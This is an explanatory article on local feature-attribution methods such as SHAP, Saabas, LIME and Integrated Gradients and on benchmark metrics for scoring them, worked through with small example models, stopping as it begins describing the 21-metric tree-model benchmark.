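# Evaluating local feature-attribution methods with benchmark metrics and human consensus explanations

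## What does a local feature-attribution method produce, and why is it hard to check?

A machine-learning model takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. A model of disease risk, for example, might use a patient's age, blood pressure and whether they have a cough. A local feature-attribution method explains a single prediction, such as one patient's risk, by giving each feature a number, its attribution, that represents the feature's share in the prediction. A positive attribution means the patient's value for that feature raised the predicted risk, and a negative one means it lowered it.

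Most methods measure how far a prediction rises or falls from a base value, usually the model's average output. If the average risk score is 20 and this patient scores 80, there are 60 points to divide among the features. An attribution of 30 for cough means cough accounts for 30 of this patient's 60 points. Cough may add a different number of points to another patient's score.

Global explanations describe what a model relies on across a whole dataset. One common global measure is how much the model's errors grow when a single feature's values are shuffled among the patients. It may show that age matters a great deal overall without explaining why one 30-year-old received a high score. Averaging the size of a feature's local attributions over many patients, however, does give a global measure.

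People want such explanations because the models in everyday use are too big to read. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model that used 2,185 features to predict how long hospital procedures would take. The model adds up the outputs of 530 decision trees. Each tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, up to ten questions deep, that ends in a number. The paper also introduced TreeExplainer, a tool for explaining such models.

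### Dividing the credit in a tree small enough to read

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) includes two decision trees small enough to work through by hand. One of them, Model A, gives a risk score of 80 to a patient with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. The four possible patients (neither symptom, fever only, cough only, both) are equally common, so the average score is 20. The score to explain is the 80 given to the patient with both symptoms.

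Neither symptom raises the score without the other, so it is not obvious how to split the 60 points between them. One way is to reveal the symptoms one at a time and track how the expected score changes. It starts at 20 and rises to 40 when we learn that the patient has a fever, because half of the patients with a fever also cough. It rises to 80 when we learn of the cough. Fever therefore gets 20 points and cough gets 40. If cough is revealed first, the numbers swap. Nothing in the model favours either order, so we average over both, which gives each symptom 30 points.

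That average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing out the gains of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", is the family of methods that explain predictions with Shapley values or approximations to them. For a model with a set $N$ of $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

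Here $S$ is a set of features already revealed, and the value function $v(S)$ is the expected output when only those features are known. The bracket is the change in expected output from revealing $i$ next. The fraction is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are only two sets, each with weight one half, so for fever in Model A the formula gives ½(40 − 20) + ½(80 − 40) = 30. The number of sets doubles with every added feature and passes half a million at 20 features, which is why researchers have put so much work into shortcuts for the calculation.

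### A shortcut that goes wrong

The Saabas method, named after its inventor, is a shortcut for trees. It follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature tested at that step. According to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, Saabas's package writes each prediction as a bias plus one contribution per feature. The calculation is quick because the expected output at any point in a tree is the average over the training examples that pass through it. But the method uses only one order of features, the order in which the tree tests them. Model A tests for fever first, so Saabas gives fever 20 and cough 40.

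Model B is the same as Model A except that a cough always adds 10 points. A patient with only a cough scores 10, a patient with both symptoms scores 90, and the average is 25. Cough now matters more, so the tree asks about it first. The expected scores for the two models are:

| What is known about the patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
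| Fever and cough | 80 | 90 |

In Model B, Saabas starts at 25, moves to 50 on the cough question and ends at 90 on the fever question, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. The Shapley calculation averages each feature's contribution over both orders. Cough adds 25 when it comes first (25 to 50) and 45 when it comes second (45 to 90), for an average of 35. Fever adds 20 when first (25 to 45) and 40 when second (50 to 90), for an average of 30.

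| | Fever, Model A | Cough, Model A | Fever, Model B | Cough, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Model B depends more on cough than Model A does, but the Saabas attribution for cough falls from 40 in Model A to 25 in Model B. Revealing a cough raises the score by exactly 5 points more in Model B than in Model A, whether or not fever is known, and the SHAP attribution for cough is also exactly 5 higher. Revealing a fever has the same effect in both models (20 points alone, 40 after cough), yet the Saabas attribution for fever doubles from Model A to Model B. Within Model B, Saabas also ranks fever above cough, although cough is the symptom with the extra effect.

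The fault grows with depth. Suppose a tree gives 80 when three independent symptoms, each present in half of cases, occur together, and 0 otherwise. The expected score goes 10, 20, 40, 80 along the path, so Saabas credits the symptoms with 10, 20 and 40 points even though they play identical roles. SHAP gives each of them 23.3. In the 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues point out that this bias is especially bad because tree-building algorithms tend to put the most important features near the top, where Saabas credits them least. They also prove that the bias disappears in one idealised case. With yes-or-no features and infinitely many completely random, fully grown trees, every order turns up equally often and Saabas values converge to SHAP values. Real tree models don't meet these conditions, because they are finite and the algorithms that build them don't choose the questions at random.

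### The theorem behind Shapley values

The case for Shapley values rests on properties that an attribution should have. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) lists three of these properties.

Local accuracy requires the base value and the attributions to add up to the model's output. Saabas satisfies this in both models, since 20 + 20 + 40 = 80 in Model A and 25 + 25 + 40 = 90 in Model B.

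Consistency compares two models, with value functions $v$ and $v'$. If

$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

for every set $S$ of other features, then the attribution of $i$ in the model with $v'$ must be at least as large as in the model with $v$. This is the test that Saabas fails on cough.

Missingness originally required that a feature absent from the input get an attribution of zero. The 2019 paper restates it more usefully as the requirement that a feature get zero if it never changes the value function, whatever else is known.

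Lundberg and Lee's theorem, that only the Shapley values have all three properties for a given value function, is not quite true as they stated it. It builds on a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young, who also assumed symmetry, meaning that two features that make the same difference in every situation must get the same attribution. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out because they argued that it follows from consistency. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives another, along with a full proof of the repaired theorem.

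The idea behind both counterexamples also applies to the two trees. If we use the same order for every model, say fever and then cough, whatever the model's layout, then fever gets 20 and cough 40 in Model A, and fever gets 20 and cough 45 in Model B. The numbers add up, cough's attribution rises from Model A to Model B as it should, fever's stays the same, and a feature with no effect would get zero. All three properties hold, but the results are not Shapley values. A fixed order lacks symmetry, since fever and cough are interchangeable in Model A but get different attributions.

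This also changes the explanation for why the Saabas method is inconsistent, which is that its order changes when the tree is rearranged, as it was between A and B. The 2019 paper attributes the inconsistency to the failure to average over all orders, but a single order is consistent as long as it is the same for every model. In practice, adding symmetry barely weakens the case for Shapley values, because hardly anyone would defend a rule that always puts fever first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), still gives the three-property version without symmetry.

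### What it means not to know a feature

Even the repaired theorem assumes a given value function, which a model usually doesn't come with. A game has a score for every team of players, but a model usually needs a value for every feature, so it can't score a patient with only half of them filled in. To find $v(S)$, a method has to replace the features outside $S$ with values from background data, which are reference inputs that stand for "feature not known".

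The simplest background is a single reference input, or baseline, whose values fill the empty slots. If the baseline for Model A is a healthy person, the starting score is 0, neither symptom alone changes it, and each symptom gets 40 of the 80 points. If the baseline is a person who has a fever but no cough, fever gets 0 and cough gets all 80. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function $x_1x_2$, which is Model A divided by 80. Both answers are correct because they explain different things: why this patient's score differs from a healthy person's, and why it differs from that of someone with only a fever.

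Because the baseline has such a strong influence and there is often no compelling reason to pick one, it is common, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes, to average over many reference inputs. There are two main ways of doing that. The marginal (or interventional) value function fills the hidden slots with values from randomly drawn background examples and ignores what is already known about the patient:

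$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{b}\bigl[f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $x_S$ holds the patient's known values and $b_{\bar S}$ the background values for the rest. The conditional (or observational) value function averages only over cases that share the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The two agree when the features are independent, as they are in Models A and B, where having a fever does not change the probability of a cough. This is why the arithmetic above did not require choosing between them.

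When features are correlated, the marginal and conditional versions of Shapley values give different attributions. The marginal version feeds the model combinations that may never occur, such as a toddler's age with an adult's weight. The conditional version can credit a feature that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the function $y^2$ and an unused second feature $x$. In their data, $y$ is nearly always 1 or 2 and $x$ is 1, except for one rare case in which both are 5. For that case, the output is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Knowing that $x$ is 5 reveals that $y$ is 5, so the conditional Shapley values split the difference equally, giving $x$ and $y$ 11.25 each.

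The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal version gave body mass index an attribution of zero. The conditional version gave it a share of the credit and reduced the shares of the other features.

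Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, because they think the right choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so a feature the model doesn't use should get no credit. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the disease rather than one model of it, so correlated genes should share the credit even if the model doesn't use them. When Chen and colleagues tested this on loan data, resetting an applicant's top-ranked features to the average cut the predicted risk of default much faster when the features were ranked by marginal values. On gene data with a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, conditional values recovered more of the 40.

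The loan result is weaker evidence than it looks. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the marginal attribution is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the change that comes from resetting feature $i$ to its average, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do well. In the gene experiment, when Chen and colleagues switched to a type of linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, marginal values spread the credit too. The choice between explanations may therefore be partly a choice about which model to train.

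Practitioners have not settled on one definition either. The original definition of SHAP used the conditional version, but according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most widely used open-source packages compute the marginal one. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) applied three reasonable background distributions to the same four functions and found the results "far from interchangeable". It is therefore better to treat Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each background distribution, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) does. The theorem guarantees a single attribution once the background distribution is fixed, but gives no basis for choosing that distribution.

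### Where the numbers come from in practice

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") works with any model. It makes many altered copies of the input by hiding random sets of features, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. LIME sets these weights by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee show that with such choices the attributions can violate local accuracy or consistency.

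Kernel SHAP is their replacement. It runs the same kind of regression, but gives a copy that keeps $k$ of the $M$ features the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has weight ¼, and a copy that keeps two has weight ⅛. If the regression includes all possible copies, its solution is exactly the Shapley values. A model with hundreds of features has too many copies to run, so Kernel SHAP uses a sample, and its results vary from run to run.

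Tree SHAP, the algorithm inside TreeExplainer, uses the structure of trees to avoid sampling. The direct exact calculation takes time that grows with $2^M$. Tree SHAP tracks all the feature sets at once in a single pass down each tree, and its running time grows with $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

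TreeExplainer offers two value functions. By default, when a tree splits on a hidden feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results in proportion to the training examples that went each way. The alternative, which produces marginal values, fills in hidden features from background examples (200 of them in the 2019 experiments) and treats the features as independent. The default needs no separate background data, but its attributions depend on the tree's structure. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) presents two trees that make identical predictions, yet the default algorithm gives the same feature a positive attribution in one and a negative attribution in the other. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) presents a similar pair in which two features swap rank, and notes that Saabas has the same weakness. Marginal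 values depend only on the predictions, so they are the same for both trees in such a pair.

Gradient methods suit neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with the input. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if one feature moved slightly, and some methods multiply it by the feature's value. The gradient at a single point can mislead, because a feature may have had a large effect on the output before the output levelled off. Integrated Gradients therefore adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but passes the difference in output backwards through the network layer by layer. None of these methods work on tree models, because their output changes in jumps.

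Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. For the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $x_1 = 5$, $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero, both methods divide the output of 216 between the two inputs. Integrated Gradients assigns 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, in proportion to their values, while Shapley values assign 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that each method is the only one that satisfies a certain list of desirable properties, and the two lists differ by a single property.

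### No list of correct answers

These differences show up in ordinary use. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). When two methods disagree about a patient, it would help to know which to trust.

Anyone can check the model's predictions against the hospital's records of how long each procedure took, but no record contains the true attribution of the patient's age. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the basic difficulty in evaluating explanations is that there is no ground truth, meaning no attribution that everyone can treat as the right answer. Exact Shapley values can stand in for one, and the 2019 paper uses them to measure the error of sampling methods. This shows how well a method approximates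 Shapley values with a certain background, but not whether those were the right values to aim for.

Whether an attribution is correct also depends on what it is meant to identify. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that produce the outcome in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction. If a flawed model relies on a spurious correlation, a good explanation of its prediction will report that reliance. Most evaluations try to measure this faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model does.

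Without known correct explanations to compare against, researchers check attributions indirectly. They can score explanations automatically, for instance by hiding the features with the highest attributions and measuring how much the output changes. This needs no human judges and works on any model, but researchers must again decide what to replace the hidden features with. They can also build a model or dataset by hand, so that its workings are known, and test whether a method recovers them, but what they build is simpler than the models people want explained.

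Researchers can also compare a method's attributions with people's. Lundberg and colleagues did this with Model A, asking participants to divide the 60 points as they saw fit. This comparison measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect or find convincing, but a plausible explanation need not be faithful. Another option is to test whether explanations help people do a task, such as predicting the model's next output. Results so far are mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports that some explanation formats have improved people's predictions, while others have made no difference or been associated with worse predictions.

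## How can an explanation be scored when the right answer is unknown?

Most automatic metrics use an explanation to predict how the model will behave, then run the model and score the prediction. For example, if an explanation gives cough the most credit for a high risk score, hiding cough should lower that score more than hiding any other feature.

### Keeping and removing features

Lundberg and colleagues built 18 of their 21 metrics on this idea. The one they call "keep positive" works as follows:

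1. Rank the features of one input by attribution, from the most positive down.
2. Hide all the features and run the model to get a starting output.
3. Restore a growing fraction of the features, starting from the top of the ranking, and run the model each time. Features with negative attributions stay hidden throughout.
4. Plot the output against the fraction kept, and take the area under the curve.

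A large area means the explanation's top-ranked features are the ones that raise the output most. Lundberg and colleagues used eleven fractions and averaged the curves over 100 test inputs and 10 models trained on different splits of the data.

For example, the model $f = 4a + 2b - 3c$ outputs 3 when all three inputs equal 1. Each input has a mean of 0, and hiding a feature sets its value to 0. The features don't interact, so the Shapley values are 4, 2 and −3. Another method might swap the values for $a$ and $b$ and give 2, 4 and −3.

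| Features kept | Output with (4, 2, −3) | Output with (2, 4, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Top one | 4 (keeps $a$) | 2 (keeps $b$) |
| Top two | 6 | 6 |

If we join the points with straight lines and count each step as one unit wide, the first area is ½(0 + 4) + ½(4 + 6) = 7 and the second is ½(0 + 2) + ½(2 + 6) = 5, so the correct explanation scores higher. But the area depends only on the signs and order of the attributions, so (400, 2, −0.1) also scores 7, although its numbers are useless as shares of the output.

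"Remove positive" starts from the complete input and hides the top-ranked features first, so the output falls quickly if the explanation is good. The outputs here are 3, −1, −3 for the correct explanation and 3, 1, −3 for the other. Their areas are −1 and 1, and a lower area is better. The two "negative" tests do the same with the features that lower the output. They can't distinguish these two explanations, because $c$ is the only such feature in both.

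The "absolute" tests rank features by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. For the correct explanation the order is $a$, $c$, $b$, and keeping the features in that order gives outputs of 0, 4, 1 and 3. The curve rises and falls because the ranking mixes features that raise the output with features that lower it, so the curve's height doesn't indicate the quality of the explanation. Lundberg and colleagues therefore plot the model's accuracy instead, reasoning that a good ranking should let the model predict well from only a few features. SHAP's *Benchmark XGBoost explanations*, a notebook in the SHAP software's documentation, likewise plots the model's error. If the recorded outcome in our example is 3, the squared errors are 9, 1, 4, 0 for the correct explanation and 9, 1, 16, 0 for the other.

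| Test | What the curve shows | Better curve |
|---|---|---|
| Keep positive | Output | Higher |
| Keep negative | Output | Lower |
| Keep absolute | Accuracy | Higher |
| Remove positive | Output | Lower |
| Remove negative | Output | Higher |
| Remove absolute | Accuracy | Lower |

Using accuracy makes the score depend on whether the model is right. If the recorded outcome were 6, hiding $c$ would make the prediction perfect, and "remove absolute" would penalize an explanation that ranked $c$ highly, even though $c$ lowered the output by 3 points. Averaging over many inputs reduces this problem if the model is accurate.

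Lundberg and colleagues ran each of the six tests with three ways of hiding a feature, which makes 18 metrics. "Mask" replaces the feature with its mean. "Resample" replaces it with the value from a random training example, repeats this 100 times and averages the outputs. "Impute" estimates the hidden values from the kept ones, using the correlations in the data and assuming the features follow a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions).

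Model A from the previous section gives 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. Suppose we keep the cough and hide the fever. Resampling gives an average output of 40, because half of the training patients have a fever. Masking sets fever to its mean, 0.5, which no patient has. The tree sends that value down one branch, so the output is either 0 or 80. The mean is a safe substitute only if the model is linear.

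Like the marginal value function, masking and resampling can also create combinations of feature values that no real patient could have. Imputation is meant to avoid this, but Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that it encourages methods to credit correlated features. The metric therefore involves the same choice as the Shapley values, and that choice can change which method scores best.

Another way to avoid strange inputs is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which retrains the model on data that lack the top-ranked features and measures how much accuracy it loses. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) notes the obvious drawback that this requires so much retraining. ROAR also measures what a new model can do without the features, which may differ from how the original model used them. Lundberg and colleagues left retraining out because they thought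 it could mislead in some situations.

### Adding up, consistency and speed

The other three of the 21 metrics hide nothing. The local-accuracy score measures how close the base value $\phi_0$ and the attributions come to adding up to the model's output, over 100 inputs:

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[(f(x) - \sum_{i=0}^{M} \phi_i)^2\bigr]}}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[f(x)^2\bigr]}}$$

Lundberg and colleagues convert σ into a score with a series of cut-offs:

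| σ below | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 |

They mention nine levels but list these eight. Presumably anything from 0.70 up scores 0.

Local accuracy depends only on the sum of the attributions. In the example, (2, 4, −3) adds up to 3 and gets a perfect score, but so does (1, 1, 1), which any method could produce by dividing the output equally among the features without using any other information about the model.

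Another weakness of the printed formula is that it divides by the size of the output, although the text describes σ as a normalised standard deviation. Suppose a model's predicted house prices average 300 (in thousands) and typically vary by 10. An explanation that gives every feature zero is wrong by about 10, so σ is about 0.03 and the score is 0.75. Dividing by the spread of the prices instead would give a σ of 1 and a score of 0.

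Lundberg and colleagues rate consistency by theory, because the number of cases an experiment would have to check for violations grows exponentially with the number of features. A method can have an exact guarantee (Tree SHAP), a guarantee that holds only with infinite sampling, or no guarantee (Saabas). The rating applies to the whole method, so it can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one by the same method. A method that always gave every feature zero would be perfectly consistent, since its attributions could never fall.

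Runtime is the time needed to explain 1,000 predictions. Lundberg and colleagues timed 100 explanations and multiplied by ten, counting any set-up time once. The zero method would also get the best score on this metric.

### Deletion and insertion

Many recent studies use a wider range of metrics. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) scored explanations of satellite-image classifiers on ten metrics from five families: faithfulness, robustness, complexity, randomisation and localisation. Localisation metrics measure how well an explanation's highlights overlap with the part of the image that contains the object.

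Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, argued against relying on localisation. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, an explanation that highlights the road is faithful but would score badly against a human-drawn box around the car. They proposed two tests that need no human judgement. Deletion greys out an image's pixels from the most to the least important and plots the probability of the predicted class, with a smaller area under the curve being better. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. These tests closely resemble "remove positive" and "keep positive". They remain standard, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends them, or ROAR, for checking explanations made with the RISE method.

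Hama and colleagues give the example of an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27. This means, roughly, that 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model stops identifying the bird.

The tests use different fillings because each has side effects. An oval patch of restored pixels on a plain grey background can look like a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often recognise what was in a small blurred region. Covering pixels can still change the output in unexpected ways. When Klotz and colleagues blacked out part of a field, the model's probability for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. An explanation can therefore do well on deletion by ranking first the pixels that lower the model's output most when turned grey, whether or not the model relied on them in the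 original image.

In regression, where the model predicts a quantity such as a price, the curve can start and end anywhere, so the raw area is hard to interpret. Hama and colleagues subtract the area under a straight line between the two ends. If we continue the example by inserting $c$ last, the correct explanation gives outputs of 0, 4, 6 and 3 and an area of 11.5. The area under the straight line from 0 to 3 is 4.5, so the score is 7. The explanation with $a$ and $b$ swapped scores 5, and the worst possible order scores −7. Hama and colleagues show that random orders average exactly 0 when the features don't interact, so the swapped explanation is much better than chance.

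When features interact, ranking them by Shapley value also may not maximize this score. Suppose three features raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 on their own, but the first two overlap, so that together they add 3.5 instead of 5. Their Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting them in that order gives outputs of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Swapping the last two gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which is a larger area under the curve, because once the first feature is in place, the second adds only 0.5 and the third adds 1. The curve reflects only one insertion order, while Shapley values average over all six.

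Hama and colleagues don't think either measure is wrong, since the two assess different things. They show that ranking features by Shapley value always gives the best insertion score when a model has no interactions, meaning its output is a sum of separate terms for each feature. The same holds for logistic regression and other models that apply an increasing function to such a sum. For other models, a method could score higher on insertion than exact Shapley values do, so a higher score doesn't necessarily indicate a better estimate of those values.

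### Does the output change by the right amount?

Rankings throw away the size of the attributions. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use the sizes in a metric called faithfulness correlation. They draw many random sets $S$ of features, all with the same number of members. For each set they add up the attributions and measure how far the output falls when those features take baseline values $\bar{x}$. The score is the correlation between the two:

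$$\operatorname{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[S = \bar{x}]})\Bigr)$$

Doubling every attribution doesn't change the correlation, and neither does adding a constant to every attribution, because the sets are all the same size. For the example model, the attributions (104, 102, 97) get a perfect score, even though the 97 indicates that $c$ greatly increases the output when it actually lowers it.

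Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error, which they call infidelity:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input and $\Phi$ holds the attributions per unit of change, so $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the fall in output that the explanation predicts. With inputs of 1 and a baseline of 0, $\Phi$ equals the ordinary attributions. A lower score is better, and attributions on the wrong scale score badly.

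But the choice of $I$ largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that if $I$ changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best explanation is the gradient. If $I$ hides random sets of features with the same weights as Kernel SHAP, the best explanation is the Shapley values. If $I$ always replaces the whole input with one fixed baseline, infidelity measures only local accuracy, so an explanation that divides the change in output equally among the features gets a perfect score.

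A good infidelity score may show only that the metric hides features in the same way as the attribution method did. For example, suppose Model A is applied to a patient with fever and cough, with a healthy person as the baseline. Hiding the fever, the cough or both lowers the output by 80 each time, and no pair of attributions can match all three falls. If the three cases are equally likely, infidelity is lowest when each symptom gets 53.3 points. The Shapley values of 40 each score worse, although they add up to the correct total of 80 and the 53.3-point attributions don't.

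### Short explanations

People can take in only a few features at a time, so some metrics reward explanations that concentrate the credit. Bhatt and colleagues turn the attributions into shares, $p_i = |\phi_i| / \sum_j |\phi_j|$, and define complexity as their entropy:

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

This is 0 when one feature has all the credit and largest when all the shares are equal. Sparseness uses the Gini index, which is better known as a measure of income inequality. With the absolute attributions sorted from smallest to largest, it is

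$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} (2i - M - 1)\,|\phi_{(i)}|}{M \sum_{i=1}^{M} |\phi_{(i)}|}$$

The index is 0 when all features have equal attributions and approaches 1 when one feature out of many has all the attribution. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the index to compare how attributions are spread in models trained in different ways. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) includes it in training so that the model learns to depend on fewer features.

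Neither formula contains the model or the input, so an explanation can get the best possible score by assigning all the credit to one random feature. A faithful explanation of a model that averages ten equal inputs gets the worst score. These metrics are therefore useful only alongside a measure of faithfulness. *NObSP* (2026), for instance, reports sparseness together with faithfulness correlation for tabular data, and warns that no single metric is neutral between families of attribution methods.

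The table below scores five explanations of $f = 4a + 2b - 3c$ on four of the metrics described so far. Local accuracy is for this one prediction, and the correlation and infidelity are calculated by hiding one feature at a time.

| Explanation | Local accuracy (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
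| (4, 2, −3): correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.06 |
| (2, 4, −3): $a$ and $b$ swapped | 1.00 | 0.85 | 2.7 | 1.06 |
| (8, 4, −6): doubled | 0 | 1.00 | 9.7 | 1.06 |
| (1, 1, 1): equal shares | 1.00 | Undefined | 8.7 | 1.10 |
| (0, 0, 3): all credit to $c$ | 1.00 | −0.96 | 18.7 | 0 |

The last explanation attributes the increase in output to $c$ alone, which is about as wrong as it could be, yet it has perfect local accuracy and the best complexity score. Of the metrics in the table, only infidelity ranks the correct explanation first without a tie, and it can do so because this model has no interactions.

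### Small changes to the input

Two nearly identical patients with the same prediction should get similar explanations. If they don't, people have reason to distrust both. Robustness metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|$$

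Researchers estimate it by randomly sampling nearby inputs. A similar metric, the local Lipschitz estimate, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Lower values are better for both metrics.

Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes, such as the same list of attributions for every patient, scores best by this standard. The standard can also penalize faithful explanations, because a model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs. Suppose Model A counts a temperature of 38 degrees or more as a fever. A coughing patient at 37.9 degrees scores 0 and one at 38 degrees scores 80, so a faithful explanation has to change sharply between them. Bhatt and colleagues use a version of the metric that avoids this case by comparing an input only with nearby data points that get the same prediction.

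Making explanations more robust can also make them more faithful. When Yeh and colleagues smoothed explanations by averaging them over nearby inputs, both sensitivity and infidelity fell in most cases. They recommend only limited smoothing, because too much produces an explanation that never changes.

### Scrambling the model

If someone destroys what a model has learned, its explanations should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a neural network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new explanation with the original. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) scores this test by averaging the correlation between the original and new explanations over all layers, with lower scores being better.

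For a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is the pair of weights, so randomizing the weights changes the explanation. Gradients also passed the test on real networks, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its pictures hardly changed no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any model.

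The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation with the original explanation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but when they ignored the signs, the explanations stayed similar. The outline of a bird was then still visible after several rounds of randomization. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, so the shape of the input remains visible in the explanation whatever the weights are.

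Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. If an explanation of a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned the correct diagnoses or randomly assigned ones, it can't be explaining how scans relate to the correct diagnoses. This test also works for tree models, which have no layers of weights to scramble. A similar check compares explanations of the same image for two different classes. These explanations should differ.

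Explanations made of fresh random numbers would pass all of these tests, because they correlate with nothing. The tests can therefore rule a method out, but passing them is little evidence that a method is right. Even a failure may reflect the task as much as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this time, as did ordinary gradients, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

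## What did the 21-metric test of explanations for tree models find?

In a May 2019 preprint, Lundberg and colleagues scored several methods for explaining tree models on 21 metrics, because a useless explanation can do well on one metric much more easily than on many at once. Their own method, TreeExplainer, ranked first overall. A revised version by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2020. It used only 15 metrics, and TreeExplainer again ranked first.

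### The data, the models and the methods

The main dataset, from a study of chronic kidney disease, covers 3,939 patients, 10,745 visits and 333 features. The models predict whether a patient will reach end-stage renal disease (kidney failure) within four years. Lundberg and colleagues explained three models: a single decision tree, a random forest (which averages many trees grown on random samples of the data) and gradient boosted trees (where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones). They repeated the test on two synthetic datasets with 60 features each. In one, the features form correlated groups. In the other, the features are independent and the outcome is linear.

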